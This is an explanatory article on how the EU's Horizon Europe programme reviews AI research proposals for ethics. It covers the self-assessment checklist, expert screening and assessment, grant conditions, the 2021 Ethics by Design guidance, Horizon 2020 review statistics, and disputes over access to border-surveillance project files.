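# How Horizon Europe reviews AI research projects for ethics

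## How an AI proposal passes through the ethics review

Horizon Europe is the European Union's research and innovation funding programme for 2021 to 2027, the successor to Horizon 2020. Its budget is around €95.5 billion, according to the European Commission's *HE Programme Guide* (2025). Universities, companies and hospitals compete for grants by submitting written proposals, often in consortia that span several countries. The Commission, the EU's executive, runs the programme together with agencies such as the Research Executive Agency (REA). Outside experts judge each proposal on excellence, impact and quality of implementation. Ethics is reviewed in a separate procedure, the ethics appraisal, and a proposal with top scientific marks can still lose its grant at this stage.

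The legal basis for the ethics review is Article 19 of Regulation 2021/695, the law that established Horizon Europe. Under the current text (EUR-Lex, 2025), funded projects must comply with ethical principles and with EU, national and international law, including the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Participating organisations must provide an ethics self-assessment covering all foreseeable ethics issues. The Commission or the funding body must systematically screen proposals and assess those with complex or serious issues more fully, with help from ethics experts at both stages. The procedure must be transparent, but the content of individual cases stays confidential. Funding bodies may depart from many of the programme's participation rules in justified cases, but not from Article 19.

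The ethics review covers AI through the Commission's checklist of ethics issues, which has had a separate AI category since 2021. Article 19 itself does not mention AI.

In a hypothetical proposal, hospitals in Spain, Poland and Norway ask for a grant to build software that reads patients' records and ranks the people waiting for treatment by urgency. Doctors see the ranking and decide whom to treat first.

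### What the hospitals declare

The hospitals start with the ethics issues table, a list of yes/no questions in the online application form. They tick yes for research on humans, personal data and non-EU countries. The last applies because of the Norwegian partner. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026), written for the university's own applicants, puts countries associated to the programme under that heading. The form's one question on AI is whether the activity involves "the development, deployment and/or use of Artificial Intelligence", as quoted in the European Society of Endocrinology's *Artificial Intelligence in Horizon Europe proposals*.

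If the hospitals answer yes to any question in the table, they must write the self-assessment. It has two sections, one on the ethical dimension of the project's aims, methods and likely impact, and the other on compliance with ethical principles and law. Each section is limited to 5,000 characters, but any further text can go in an annex to the main proposal.

The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) explains what belongs in those boxes. Its AI checklist has nine questions, five of which apply to Horizon Europe. The other four concern weapons and apply only to the European Defence Fund, a separate programme.

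| Question | What a "yes" obliges the applicant to explain | Documents to supply or keep on file |
|---|---|---|
| Does the activity develop, deploy or use AI? | How participants or users will learn that they are dealing with AI, what its limits and risks are, and how it reaches decisions; how the team will avoid bias in data and algorithm; how it will respect fundamental rights; the ethics risks and the measures against them | Risk assessment with mitigation plan, and ethics approvals, where relevant |
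| Could the AI stigmatise people or discriminate against them? | The measures against bias, discrimination and stigma | None listed |
| Does the AI interact with, replace or influence human decision-making? | How humans will keep meaningful control over the most important aspects of the decision; how the people affected will learn of the AI's role | Information sheets or consent forms, where relevant |
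| Could the AI have negative social or environmental effects, through its intended use or a plausible alternative use? | Why the project needs this technology; the ethics risks and the measures against them, from research to the time after deployment | In serious or complex cases, an algorithmic impact or human rights assessment |
| Does the AI raise any other ethical issue, such as covert or addictive systems? | How the team will address the issue | Risk assessment with mitigation plan |

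The question about human decision-making is probably the hardest for the hospitals. A doctor with forty patients and little time may just follow the list. The Commission wants a "detailed explanation" of meaningful control, and merely stating that the doctor has the last word would hardly be enough. For the question about alternative uses, the hospitals have to imagine who else might want the urgency scores, such as an insurer. Applicants who cannot yet identify the risks must describe how they will detect and handle them later, or explain why they need no such procedure.

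Projects that only use AI must also answer the ethics questions because, according to the Commission's guide, how someone deploys or uses an AI system may change its ethical characteristics. Suppose the hospitals bought a program built to forecast how many beds a ward will need, and used its output to order the waiting list. They would not have developed any AI, but a planning tool would now affect who gets treated first.

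The European Commission's guide, *How to complete your ethics self-assessment*, has barely changed. In version 1.0, from March 2021, the AI section applied to the "development or/and use" of AI. Version 2.0, from July 2021, added "deployment" to that wording and included the rules for the defence fund and the Digital Europe programme. Commission slides from March 2026 still refer applicants to version 2.0, which describes the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, as a proposal awaiting adoption.

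### Who judges whether the software works

Applicants must also show that their AI is technically robust, which the Commission explains as dependable and resilient to changes. When the programme began, the scientific evaluators judged robustness under the excellence criterion, and the ethics experts then took that judgement into account.

It makes sense for the ethics experts to leave the engineering to the scientific evaluators, because the ethics experts work from the application material and have no software to test. If the scientific evaluators doubted that a model trained on Spanish records would work in Poland, the ethics experts could treat that doubt as a risk to Polish patients and look for safeguards in the self-assessment.

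The arrangement has since loosened for at least one type of grant. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions (MSCA) are the EU's grants for doctoral training and researchers' careers. In June 2025 the MSCA blog's *PF* (2025) told applicants for postdoctoral fellowships that they no longer had to address technical robustness under excellence. They still had to describe AI there like any other key method and cover its ethical implications in the self-assessment. Under the Commission's guide, applicants must still demonstrate robustness and safety. The ethics experts may therefore have less scientific judgement to rely on when they review these fellowships.

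### Screening, and for some proposals assessment

Only proposals that pass the scientific threshold and have a chance of being funded go on to the ethics experts. The hospitals ticked yes several times in the issues table, so their proposal goes to full screening. If they had ticked no in every row, qualified staff could have done a pre-screening, a quick check to confirm that the proposal raises no ethics issues.

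Two ethics experts read the whole proposal, as well as the self-assessment, during the scientific evaluation or soon after it, according to the European Commission's slides *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022). *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026) describes three possible outcomes. If the experts find no ethics issues, they clear the proposal. If they find ordinary issues, they list them and leave the project to handle them under national and European law. If the issues are serious or complex, they send the proposal to an ethics assessment.

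At this stage the experts cannot impose ethics requirements, meaning specific conditions the project must meet. They can oblige the project to appoint an outside ethics advisor or board, and they can order a later check or review. The University of Ljubljana calls such an obligation "conditional ethics clearance", but the Commission uses that term only for the assessment.

The two experts would have good grounds to treat the patient-ranking tool as serious or complex and send it on to assessment, because the hospitals' project involves health records and a doctor who works from a machine's list. Fernandez-Ranada's examples of such cases include profiling of individuals and intrusive data processing such as data mining. The University of Ljubljana adds sensitive personal data and AI applications in which humans and machines cooperate. But the experts would not have to send the project on,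 since only proposals that involve human embryos or human embryonic stem cells go to assessment automatically. The *Manual for Ethics Experts* (2024), which covers MSCA postdoctoral fellowships, instructs experts to "focus only on serious and complex cases". If the two experts who screen an AI project consider it ordinary, no larger panel looks at it before the grant begins.

The assessment takes place before anyone signs the grant agreement. At least four external experts carry it out, one of them as rapporteur. They go through the full issues table again, together with the screening results and any further documents from the applicant. They can reach these outcomes:

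- **Ethics clearance.** The proposal handles its issues well enough, and its ethics section passes into the contract mostly unchanged.
- **Conditional clearance.** The panel attaches at least one ethics requirement.
- **Request for additional information.** This is an intermediate step, for material that the applicant can easily gather.
- **Second assessment.** The panel resorts to this only in exceptional cases, when it cannot formulate a suitable list of requirements.

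A proposal can be refused only after a second assessment. A refused proposal is ineligible for funding, and the applicant receives the decision, the reasons and instructions for an appeal. The experts supply the opinion, but the Commission is formally responsible, or the funding body if the Commission has delegated the task. The process favours fixing proposals over refusing them, since a panel that can think of workable conditions has no reason to refuse.

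### How a condition becomes part of the contract

Suppose the panel grants the hospitals conditional clearance with three requirements. The hospitals must appoint an independent ethics advisor. Before signing the grant agreement, they must explain how a doctor can override the software's ranking. Six months into the project, they must deliver a report on whether the software ranks patients differently by sex, age or origin.

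The deadline determines where each condition is recorded. The hospitals write the override procedure into the description of the action, the annex to the grant agreement that sets out what the project will do. The bias report is due after the project starts, so it becomes an "ethics deliverable". The Commission's IT system places it in an automatically generated work package named "ethics requirements", alongside the scientific work packages. The hospitals must then deliver the report, just as they must deliver their research results.

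Under Annex 5 of the model contract, the European Commission's *HE MGA* (2026), activities that raise ethical issues must meet the ethics panels' additional requirements, including any that follow from a later check or audit. The self-assessment also becomes part of the agreement, so a promise the hospitals made in their 5,000 characters can become an obligation.

Even after EU clearance, the hospitals still need whatever permissions their own ethics committees and data protection authorities require before they start any task that raises ethical issues. They must keep the documents on file and hand them over on request, with an English summary if necessary.

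The advisor the panel required must come from outside the consortium, have no conflict of interest, and know both the research area and its ethics. The advisor guides the team during the project and reports to the Commission. If a project spans more fields than one person can cover, a board does the same job. The project can pay either from its grant. An ethics mentor is a lighter arrangement, in which a colleague from the researcher's own institution gives advice, usually unpaid, and has no duty to report to the Commission. The difference matters for this project because a mentor employed by one of the hospitals would have an obvious reason to tolerate delays.

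### Checks, audits and sanctions

During the project, the Commission or the funding body can examine the project's ethics again, either on the recommendation of the screening or assessment experts or on its own initiative. The lightest form is an ethics check, in which the project officer or an ethics officer goes through the information the hospitals provide, with expert help if needed. An ethics review is more thorough. Up to five external experts conduct it and may visit the hospitals. In both cases, the officials can invite the team to a meeting in Brussels. An ethics audit is for substantial breaches of ethical principles, research integrity or law.

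Ethics checks and reviews are mainly meant to help projects deal with their ethics issues, and the mildest consequence is an amendment to the grant agreement. For a serious breach of ethics rules, the granting authority may reduce the grant in proportion to the gravity and duration of the breach. It may also suspend payments if it only suspects such a breach, but it must first notify the beneficiary and allow 30 days for a response. Serious or repeated breaches in one EU grant can also cost the same organisation money in another. In severe cases, the Commission can end a grant.

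Under the contract, the authority "may" reduce or suspend funding. Article 19 is worded more strictly and requires the authorities to reject or terminate a project once they have established that it is ethically unacceptable.

### What binds and what is only advice

The hospitals must comply with the Regulation and the signed grant agreement, which includes the panel's requirements and the description of the action. Much of the rest is only recommended. The Commission "highly" recommends an ethics advisor for AI projects with significant risks, but the hospitals have to appoint one only if the experts require it. It strongly encourages applicants to use the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, a self-check questionnaire. It also recommends Ethics by Design, a method for turning ethical principles into tasks for developers, which is covered in separate guidance from 2021.

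The self-assessment guide falls between the two. In it, the European Commission describes the guide as "no more than a 'how to' guide". But every ethics summary report, the document that tells applicants the result of the review, contains a standard clause saying that beneficiaries "must follow the guidance" for each ethics issue that applies to them. The University of Ljubljana quotes this clause in full. A hospital that treated the AI section as optional would therefore be taking a risk, even if no panel had set it a requirement.

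## What the 2021 Ethics by Design guidance asks of developers

Under Ethics by Design, a team deals with ethical problems while building an AI system, much as engineers deal with security or reliability. *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*, by Brandt Dainow and Philip Brey of the University of Twente in the Netherlands, sets out the version meant for Horizon Europe applicants. DG Research and Innovation, the Commission department that sets the programme's ethics rules, requested the text, and version 1.0 is dated 25 November 2021.

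Ethics by Design grew out of two research projects that the EU funded under Horizon 2020. SHERPA studied the ethics of "smart information systems", and SIENNA studied genomics, human enhancement, and AI and robotics. In SHERPA's *Ethics by Design*, the project team warned DG Research and Innovation and the REA that researchers in EU programmes knew too little about the ethical issues of AI, and that the EU risked funding harmful systems. The team recommended training and guidelines built around Ethics by Design. SIENNA developed the method further. *Multi-stakeholder Strategy and Practical Tools for Ethical AI and Robotics* (Resseguier, Brey and colleagues, 2021) reports that SIENNA's stakeholders wanted practical instructions rather than more high-level principles. An annex to that report contains an earlier version of the 2021 guidance, with some notable differences in wording.

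### An optional method full of "MUST"

The guidance carries a disclaimer on its second page that it "does not constitute official EU guidance". It creates no new obligations, and applicants do not have to use the method. However, the lists of ethical requirements in Part 1 use "MUST", in capitals, 23 times.

The simplest reading of the guidance is that the method is optional, but a team that adopts it must meet its requirements. Some of the requirements apply even to teams that don't adopt it. For example, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires projects to process personal data lawfully.

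Applicants have less freedom than the disclaimer suggests. The European Commission instructs them to use "the ethics by design methodology for highly innovative activities" in its self-assessment guide, which beneficiaries must follow. If the hospitals promise in their self-assessment to apply the method, the promise can bind them. Outsiders also tend to overlook the disclaimer. AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) adopts the guidance's definition of the method and calls the document an "EU Commission Paper".

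No later version of the 2021 guidance seems to have appeared. The Commission has updated its separate guidelines on researchers' use of generative AI more quickly. It launched them in 2024, and its *Updated guidance on generative AI in research* announces their second revision. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines* (2026) dates that revision to 8 May 2026.

### What the principles require

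Dainow and Brey start from six principles: respect for human agency; privacy and data governance; fairness; individual, social and environmental well-being; transparency; and accountability and oversight. They ground these in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and draw on the ethics guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel set up by the Commission.

Human agency covers autonomy, dignity and freedom. An AI system must not decide fundamental personal matters "without human oversight and possibilities for redress". These are matters that people normally settle by free choice, such as health, work or individual rights. The same rule applies to fundamental economic, social and political issues that societies normally settle together. In the hospital project, a doctor makes the final decision, so there is oversight, at least formally. But redress requires a way for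 a patient who drops down the list to challenge the ranking, and the doctor's override button doesn't provide one.

Developers must also make sure that the system does not coerce, deceive or manipulate anyone, and they must not "purposely" stimulate attachment or addiction. The word "purposely" leaves a gap, because a companion app tuned to maximise the time people spend on it could make them attached or addicted without anyone having planned it. People affected by a system must receive comprehensible information about its logic and its likely consequences for them.

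The transparency requirements vary in strength. The strictest ones cover disclosure. Users must know that they are dealing with an AI, and developers must openly communicate its purpose, capabilities, limitations, benefits and risks. Developers must also keep records of their ethical decisions, such as how they removed bias from a dataset. But they only have to "consider" suitable measures for traceability, the ability to reconstruct how the system was built and what it did. And "whenever relevant", they "should" describe how the system's decisions will be explainable to users, including the reasons for them "where possible". The wording is probably weaker here because the reasons behind a neural network's output can be very hard to establish, while a label identifying an AI is easy to add. Developers cannot cite trade secrets as grounds for disclosing nothing if they can show the material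 confidentially to a trusted third party.

Only two of the 23 MUSTs concern accountability and oversight. The team must document how it will detect harmful effects, stop them and prevent them from recurring. The system must also allow human oversight and control, unless "compelling reasons" show that oversight is unnecessary. Dainow and Brey add that this justification should explain how humans will understand the system's decisions and override them. That makes little sense, because a team arguing that its system needs no oversight has little reason to describe how people will exercise it. In the SIENNA version, oversight was a "should", but the features for understanding and overriding decisions were meant for AI systems in general. The sentence seems to have been attached to the justification by mistake during editing.

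The provisions on complaints became weaker between SIENNA's proposals and the Commission's 2021 guidance. Resseguier and colleagues wanted organisations to have formal complaint procedures and mechanisms for redress. Under the 2021 text, a team should consider, "whenever relevant", how people can report complaints and how it will evaluate and answer them. The text also states, though only "as a general principle", that independent third parties should be able to audit all AI systems, including the tools and procedures used to develop them.

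### From principles to 63 tasks

Dainow and Brey use five layers, each more concrete than the one above, to turn the principles into daily work. The first layer is the principles themselves, the second is the ethical requirements, and the third is guidelines, which are mostly tasks for particular points in development. The fourth is the team's own way of working, such as Agile, in which programmers build software in short repeated cycles. The fifth is tools such as Datasheets for Datasets, a method for documenting a dataset that helps developers assess its ethical characteristics.

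Because teams work in different ways, the tasks follow a generic model with six phases:

| Phase | Numbered tasks | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification of objectives | 2 | Ask the groups that the system will affect which ethical issues they see |
| Specification of requirements | 5 | Write a plan that names who will carry out and monitor the ethics tasks |
| High-level design | 21 | Design a way for the system to record its decisions for human review |
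| Data collection and preparation | 6 | Carry out a formal bias assessment of imported data |
| Detailed design and development | 21 | Check the algorithm itself for bias |
| Testing and evaluation | 8 | Try to predict the consequences of the system's operations |

Teams can repeat or rearrange the phases, but they have to fit the tasks into their own methodology. Earlier versions of the method included ready-made mappings for Agile and two other common methodologies. The 2021 guidance mentions them only in a footnote.

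Under the guidance, a project should not proceed if its aim is fundamentally incompatible with the principles. Developers should assume that any data they gather is "biased, skewed or incomplete until proven otherwise". In the last phase, a system that works but fails its ethical requirements does not count as finished.

The tasks rarely include a pass mark, however. The hospitals would have to assess their data for bias, but they would get no figure for the largest acceptable difference between men and women. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, proposes a stricter approach, in which the team moves a model forward or rolls it back depending on whether it meets measurable thresholds at each stage. Catapang has not yet tested whether this works better. A single threshold for all of Horizon Europe would be hard to defend, but Dainow and Brey could have asked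 each team to set its own before testing.

### One requirement from start to finish

Suppose the hospitals add a chat program that asks patients about their symptoms. The principle of transparency requires that patients know they are talking to an AI. The team need not do much about this while setting objectives, because transparency mostly concerns the system's architecture and detailed design. In the requirements phase, the team compares its draft specifications with the ethical requirements and adds a way to inform patients.

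During high-level design, the team must make sure that people are told wherever they could mistake part of the system for a human. Dainow and Brey warn that a label may not be enough, since some people don't know what "chatbot" means. The hospitals might therefore write "You are talking to a computer program" and avoid giving the program a nurse's name and photo. The programmers then build the notice during detailed design, although none of that phase's 21 tasks mentions it.

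Finally, the team tests whether users understand that they are dealing with a "non-human agent". If elderly patients in the test group think a nurse is typing, the program fails, even if it displays a large notice. The team has to treat the failure as seriously as a bug and fix it. This test shows the method at its best because it measures what patients understand, whereas a team could comply with a disclosure rule just by adding a label.

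The ranking tool is less straightforward because its end-users are the doctors, and the patients never see it. A separate design task covers the patients by requiring the team to create mechanisms to inform people when they are subject to a system's decisions.

### How much is enough

Few projects need all 63 tasks. Teams should apply them "to a degree matching the type of research", which ranges from basic research to work on something close to a product. The degree also depends on how the system affects people. Dainow and Brey compare a system that approves personal loans with one that manages appointments. The loan system must be able to explain each decision in a form humans can read, because each decision affects an individual. The appointment system needs less transparency because it may have only a limited impact on people's lives.

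The hospitals' tool belongs with the loan example because a late place on a waiting list can damage someone's health, even though the tool produces a schedule, as the appointment system does. The comparison is useful because it directs attention to the consequences of a decision rather than the type of software.

If a team believes it cannot technically meet a requirement, the importance of that requirement "will be a factor in determining approval". Dainow and Brey do not say whose approval they mean, which is odd because following the guidance is optional.

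### Systems that someone else built

Part 3 is for projects that deploy or use AI, including systems acquired from others. In slides on the programme's ethics rules, Karatzas (2022) lists due diligence as a requirement for all AI systems "used or developed" in Horizon Europe projects. Dainow and Brey likewise hold an organisation responsible for any AI system it uses, whoever built it.

A team that buys a finished product should choose the one best able to meet the ethical requirements. If it commissions a custom system, it should prefer a developer who uses Ethics by Design or accepts the requirements. The team should check compliance itself as far as possible, though at first it may be enough for the vendor to explain its ethical oversight and show samples of its documentation. Once the system is running, the team should monitor it and give users and affected people a way to complain. Part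 1 calls for a complaint channel "whenever relevant", but the instruction here has no such qualifier.

This advice suits a finished product, such as a hospital-bed forecasting program. It is harder to apply if the hospitals build their ranking tool on a commercial general-purpose language model, rented over the internet, that reads doctors' notes and suggests urgency scores. The hospitals would then be buying access to the model and developing everything around it, so Parts 2 and 3 would both apply. Dainow and Brey do not discuss this combination.

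The hospitals could still compare scores by sex, age and origin, log every score, let doctors override the scores and tell patients about the tool. Dainow and Brey also accept black-box testing, in which examiners judge a system from the outside, when its inner workings cannot be inspected.

The hospitals would depend on the vendor for other tasks. They should analyse the training data and, whenever possible, be able to return to earlier states of the system and determine which training data it used. They could do none of this if the vendor kept the data secret and replaced the model every few months. They should also delete any personal data in the deployed tool, unless they can show that this would seriously impair its purpose, but they could hardly delete anything from a model on the vendor's servers.

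The hospitals would seem to have to pick only the most transparent model on the market, even if its vendor disclosed very little, because the text uses the phrases "most capable" and "to the degree possible". A project team could therefore follow Part 3 faithfully and still know almost nothing about the model underneath its tool. On a stricter reading, the hospitals would have to drop the model, because Dainow and Brey write that without sufficient transparency, no one can determine whether a system complies.

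### The checklist and the forgotten comments

Annex I turns the requirements into a checklist with "Yes" and "No" columns. Only teams that tick "No" have to explain how they will mitigate the risks. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a study of AI ethics checklists, reports that their main benefit may be to prompt discussions that would otherwise not happen. A "Yes" with no explanation is unlikely to prompt such a discussion.

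The annex has two rows on accountability and oversight, compared with six on transparency. One of the two covers detecting and stopping harmful effects. The other covers whether the system allows human oversight "when relevant", and no longer includes the demand for compelling reasons. The annex is meant for the first phase, when the team sets its objectives, but several rows describe finished software, such as "The system keeps records of the decisions made". A team that answers yes at that stage can only be promising to build a system that does this.

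The checklist also sets different standards from the main text. In the main text, people must not lose the ability to make "basic decisions" about their own lives. In the checklist, this becomes "all decisions". The hospitals could never honestly tick that item, because patients don't choose their place on a waiting list even without AI. The checklist's row on addiction omits the word "purposely", so the companion app, which passes under the main text, would fail under the checklist. These differences are probably drafting errors, but an applicant who worked only from the checklist would be applying different rules.

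The privacy section shows clearer signs of haste, as two comments from reviewers or editors remain in the published text. One begins "Can we think of adding requirements on data trusts", which are arrangements for managing data on other people's behalf. The other is a request for recommendations tailored to different types of data, such as training data and production data. The privacy requirements include neither addition. The second suggestion was good, because the records used to train the hospitals' software raise different problems from the records it processes every day.

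### Three objections to the method

Brey and Dainow have responded to three criticisms, one of which is that they chose the values in advance. They reply that the six values have broad international support and largely reflect human rights, and that teams may add or remove values. This is a fair defence of the list, and Horizon Europe projects have to respect fundamental rights in any case. But a team that adds a value must work out the corresponding requirements and tasks itself, and the method is supposed to save teams that work.

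People can also agree on the names of values but disagree about what they mean. For example, two hospitals could both endorse fairness but disagree about whether a patient's age should affect the ranking. *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition* (Bayerl, 2026) draws on six European use cases and suggests that AI developers may treat the meaning of ethical principles as much more fluid than abstract frameworks do.

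Critics also object that the method leaves too little room for reflection. Brey and Dainow respond by distinguishing routine issues, such as privacy and algorithmic bias, from special issues particular to a project. They argue that because engineers usually lack training in ethical analysis, it is better to give them ready-made tasks for the routine issues. An early impact assessment, preferably with an ethicist, should identify the special issues.

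The division of labour is sensible, but the guidance supports it only weakly. The impact assessment is only "recommended", the ethicist takes part "if available", and the team consults stakeholders "whenever possible and relevant". A busy team could skip most of the reflection and still complete many of the tasks. Dealing with bias is also less routine than Brey and Dainow suggest. In another annex to the SIENNA report, Resseguier and colleagues argue that principle-based ethics tends to be too abstract and to neglect the social inequalities behind the data. The hospitals' old records, for instance, might show lower urgency for patients who had trouble getting to a specialist. A programmer who only checked whether every group appeared in the data would miss this.

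The last criticism is that the method is too cumbersome, with some 30 pages to read and dozens of tasks to carry out. Brey and Dainow reply that nobody can take ethics seriously in a few hours, and that a team has to learn the method only once. They add that a project can take several person-years, so even half a percent of that time could come to weeks or months. That estimate is too high. With 220 working days a year, half a percent of five person-years is five and a half days, or about 40 minutes for each of the 63 tasks. A postdoctoral fellow working alone for two years would have about two days. A large consortium could find the time more easily, but a small project would have to spend far more than half a percent of its time or leave out most of the tasks.

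When the guidance came out, there was little experience to show what the method requires in practice. A month earlier, Jansen, Henschke and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics by Design and Research Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, a SHERPA report that Brey co-wrote, acknowledged that "not a lot of practice" had built up in actual use cases. Two SHERPA training courses that October drew 39 and 31 participants.

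The term "Ethics by Design" has since become more widely used than the guidance itself. The University of Ljubljana recommends Ethics by Design to its researchers but cites a later article by Brey and Dainow instead of the guidance. The medical AI project CLASSICA has its own "ethics by design" approach to bias, which includes testing performance by sex and age. According to the summary of its report, this approach is based on the AI Act, the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines and World Health Organization guidance. Researchers who report using Ethics by Design may therefore never have read the guidance's list of 63 tasks.

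## What review statistics and requests for files show

Two studies from 2021 counted the outcomes when ethics experts reviewed Horizon 2020 proposals. Neither has figures on AI, because the programme's checklist had no AI category. AI projects could appear only under other headings, such as research on humans, personal data or "other ethics issues".

### What experts found and applicants missed

*Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) examined 8,482 proposals on the main funding lists between 2016 and 2019. The proposals were submitted to the European Research Council (ERC) and to two MSCA schemes, individual fellowships and doctoral training networks. Of these, 4,936 (58%) received conditional clearance. The other 3,546 either raised no ethics issues or already dealt with them well enough.

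In the conditionally cleared proposals, applicants declared 8,002 ethics issues, and the experts found 18,283. The gap was widest in physical sciences and engineering, which includes information science, where applicants declared 1,367 issues and experts found 4,576. Buljan and colleagues suggest that applicants in these fields may often not realise that a new prototype or piece of software raises ethics issues once people test it. The hospitals' programmers could easily make this mistake by forgetting that the doctors trying out the ranking tool are also research participants.

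These figures make applicants look worse than they are, because Buljan and colleagues left out the 42% of proposals that needed no conditions. They also worked from anonymised records, without the text of the proposals, and treated the experts' judgement as correct. The gap would look the same if the experts had flagged too many issues.

Some of what the experts added was probably paperwork. The largest differences in absolute numbers were in the categories for non-EU countries and for environment, health and safety, which Buljan and colleagues describe as more legal in nature, with their own documents and procedures. A missing permit is a real omission, but supplying it may not change the research.

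De Waele, Wizel and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics appraisal procedure in 79,670 Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals*, covered all seven years of Horizon 2020, but only for the MSCA. Experts screened 14,724 of these proposals, with the following results:

| Result of the screening | Applicant declared no issue | Applicant declared an issue |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 3,519 | 570 |
| Conditional clearance | 2,637 | 5,180 |
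| Conditional clearance plus an ethics check | 84 | 374 |
| No clearance | 0 | 1 |
| Incomplete data | 1,565 | 794 |

The left-hand column has the best evidence in either study that the review adds something. Leaving aside the incomplete records, 6,240 applicants declared no ethics issue, and the experts still set requirements for 2,721 of them, or 44%. A system that relied on applicants' declarations would have missed them all. But the table doesn't separate minor requirements, such as filing a consent form, from major ones, such as redesigning an experiment.

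In the sample that Buljan and colleagues studied, over 99% of the requirements for MSCA projects fell due after the grant agreement was signed, compared with 26% for ERC projects. Before signing, the funder can withhold the whole grant until the applicant complies, but afterwards it has to rely on the sanctions in the contract. Buljan and colleagues could not explain the difference, though they mention that it might come from how each funder organises its reviews.

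The 58% figure would be a poor guide to Horizon Europe, because the experts who do the first screening can no longer set ethics requirements themselves. Many proposals that would once have received requirements probably now go ahead without any.

### Few checks and one refusal

Of the 14,724 screened proposals, the experts flagged 458 (3.1%) for an ethics check during the project and refused clearance to one. De Waele and colleagues knew of no ethics audits in the MSCA during the whole programme.

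They suggest that early review, together with good communication between project officers and applicants, may reduce the need for later checks. If so, 3.1% is a sign of success. A sceptic could read the same figure as a sign that the review has little effect. On that view, experts set thousands of requirements but almost never stop a project and seldom check what happened afterwards.

Both readings would lead us to expect few checks and few refusals, so the data cannot show which is right. That would require knowing whether projects met their requirements, whether they changed their plans as a result, and what the checks found. De Waele and colleagues could not establish how many of the 458 recommended checks took place. They also could not identify the proposals that went on to a full ethics assessment, so there may have been more refusals than the one they recorded.

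The number of checks also depends on administrative habits. In 2014, reviewers flagged 21 of 23 proposals in COFUND, a scheme that co-finances other organisations' fellowship programmes. They flagged none in the following six years, because the research topics are unknown at the time of application and flagging nearly every proposal had created unnecessary work. The agency monitors these projects through compulsory ethics reports instead.

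The share of individual fellowships flagged for a check fell from 4.2% in 2017 to 0.4% in 2020. Researchers are unlikely to have become that much more ethical in three years, and Buljan and colleagues found no sign that applicants got better at spotting ethics issues between 2016 and 2019.

Both studies have an author employed by the REA, which manages the MSCA (David Pina in the first, Ilse De Waele in the second), and both disclose this. The link is no reason to distrust the counts, and it probably helped the researchers get data that outsiders rarely see. However, the favourable explanation for the low number of checks calls for some caution, because De Waele was judging a procedure run partly by her own employer. Buljan and colleagues were more guarded and wrote that they had no evidence on outcomes to show whether the MSCA or the ERC procedure worked better.

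### Where the AI projects are

The European Research Executive Agency (REA) has counted more than 1,200 projects since 2014 that focus on AI or use AI tools. They have received over €1.7 billion from Horizon 2020 and Horizon Europe. About 75% of them are MSCA projects, so the MSCA statistics are more relevant to AI than they might seem.

However, the agency found these projects by searching titles, abstracts and keywords for more than fifty AI-related terms, not by using the applicants' answers to the AI question in the ethics issues table. Its count also does not show what the ethics experts decided.

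Both studies cover few grants to large consortia, like the one the hospitals want. They also cover few of the projects that have caused the most public argument, in which companies, universities and authorities develop surveillance technology for the EU's borders. Journalists and campaigners have requested the files on those projects to try to find out how the ethics review handled them.

### Requests for the border files

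AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, spent more than a year trying to assess the methods and ethics of EU-funded border projects. Its researcher Fabio Chiusi wrote, "We failed". *Automating EU Borders, Broken Checks and Balances* (Chiusi, 2024) describes what happened with ROBORDER, a completed Horizon 2020 project that developed unmanned border-patrol vehicles capable of operating in swarms.

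Chiusi's team asked how the project had evaluated the performance of its system. The REA first refused on grounds of public security but eventually provided information on the methodology. It withheld the names and affiliations of the people involved in the ethics review to protect their privacy and integrity. It also cited the consortium's commercial interests, saying competitors could exploit the information.

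The team also requested an early planning document that summarised the system's intended uses and its user, ethical, legal and security requirements. The REA refused to release any of it, even in redacted form, because it contained sensitive details about border surveillance. This refusal is the more troubling one, because a description of the components might well help someone evade the system, but it is harder to see why every line about ethical requirements would.

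Other requests faced limits on the number of documents. AlgorithmWatch reports in *An Offer You Can’t Refuse* (2024) that it asked for 88 documents from a project called NESTOR. The REA gave it three working days to cut the request to ten documents and said it would otherwise narrow the request itself. EU law allows an institution to seek a "fair solution" with the applicant when a request covers a very large number of documents.

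The NESTOR documents ran from 10 to around 380 pages each, so the REA had grounds for calling that request "very large". It had weaker grounds when AlgorithmWatch sent separate requests about three other projects, EURMARS, iMARS and FLEXI-cross. The REA merged them and treated the total of 20 documents as "very large" too. It said that it groups requests from the same applicant, that requests had increased notably and that its staff were already overburdened.

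AlgorithmWatch showed that a determined outsider could not find out how good the ethics reviews of these projects were, but it did not show that the reviews were poor.

### The lie detector case

The EU courts have considered how much of a project's ethics work the public may see. The case concerned iBorderCtrl, a Horizon 2020 project that received €4.5 million to develop a prototype for border control. Travellers would answer questions on a webcam at home before their trip, and software would analyse their facial expressions to assess whether they were lying. Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist and Pirate Party politician, asked the REA for the project's documents. He received only some of them and sued in March 2019.

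On 15 December 2021, the EU's General Court annulled part of the REA's decision. According to a digest by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the agency had failed to decide on the part of Breyer's request that concerned the project's authorisation. It had also withheld passages about general questions that would arise whatever the system's design, and the exception for commercial interests did not cover those passages.

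The judges also held that a "confidential" label from the consortium was not enough to keep a document secret. The label is a sign that the content is sensitive, but the agency itself still has to examine each document.

The court ruled that the REA could withhold assessments of the legal and ethical implications specific to iBorderCtrl, and the planned solutions, as commercially sensitive. This was the material that mattered most for evaluating the ethics review. It would still have to be released if there were an overriding public interest in disclosure, but the judges found that Breyer had not shown one. They held that the rules on publishing project results already served the public's interest in EU-funded research.

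Under the ruling, a general discussion of whether lie detection software can be fair may become public, but an analysis of whether this particular software is fair may stay secret. Outsiders would need that analysis to tell whether the ethics review had changed anything.

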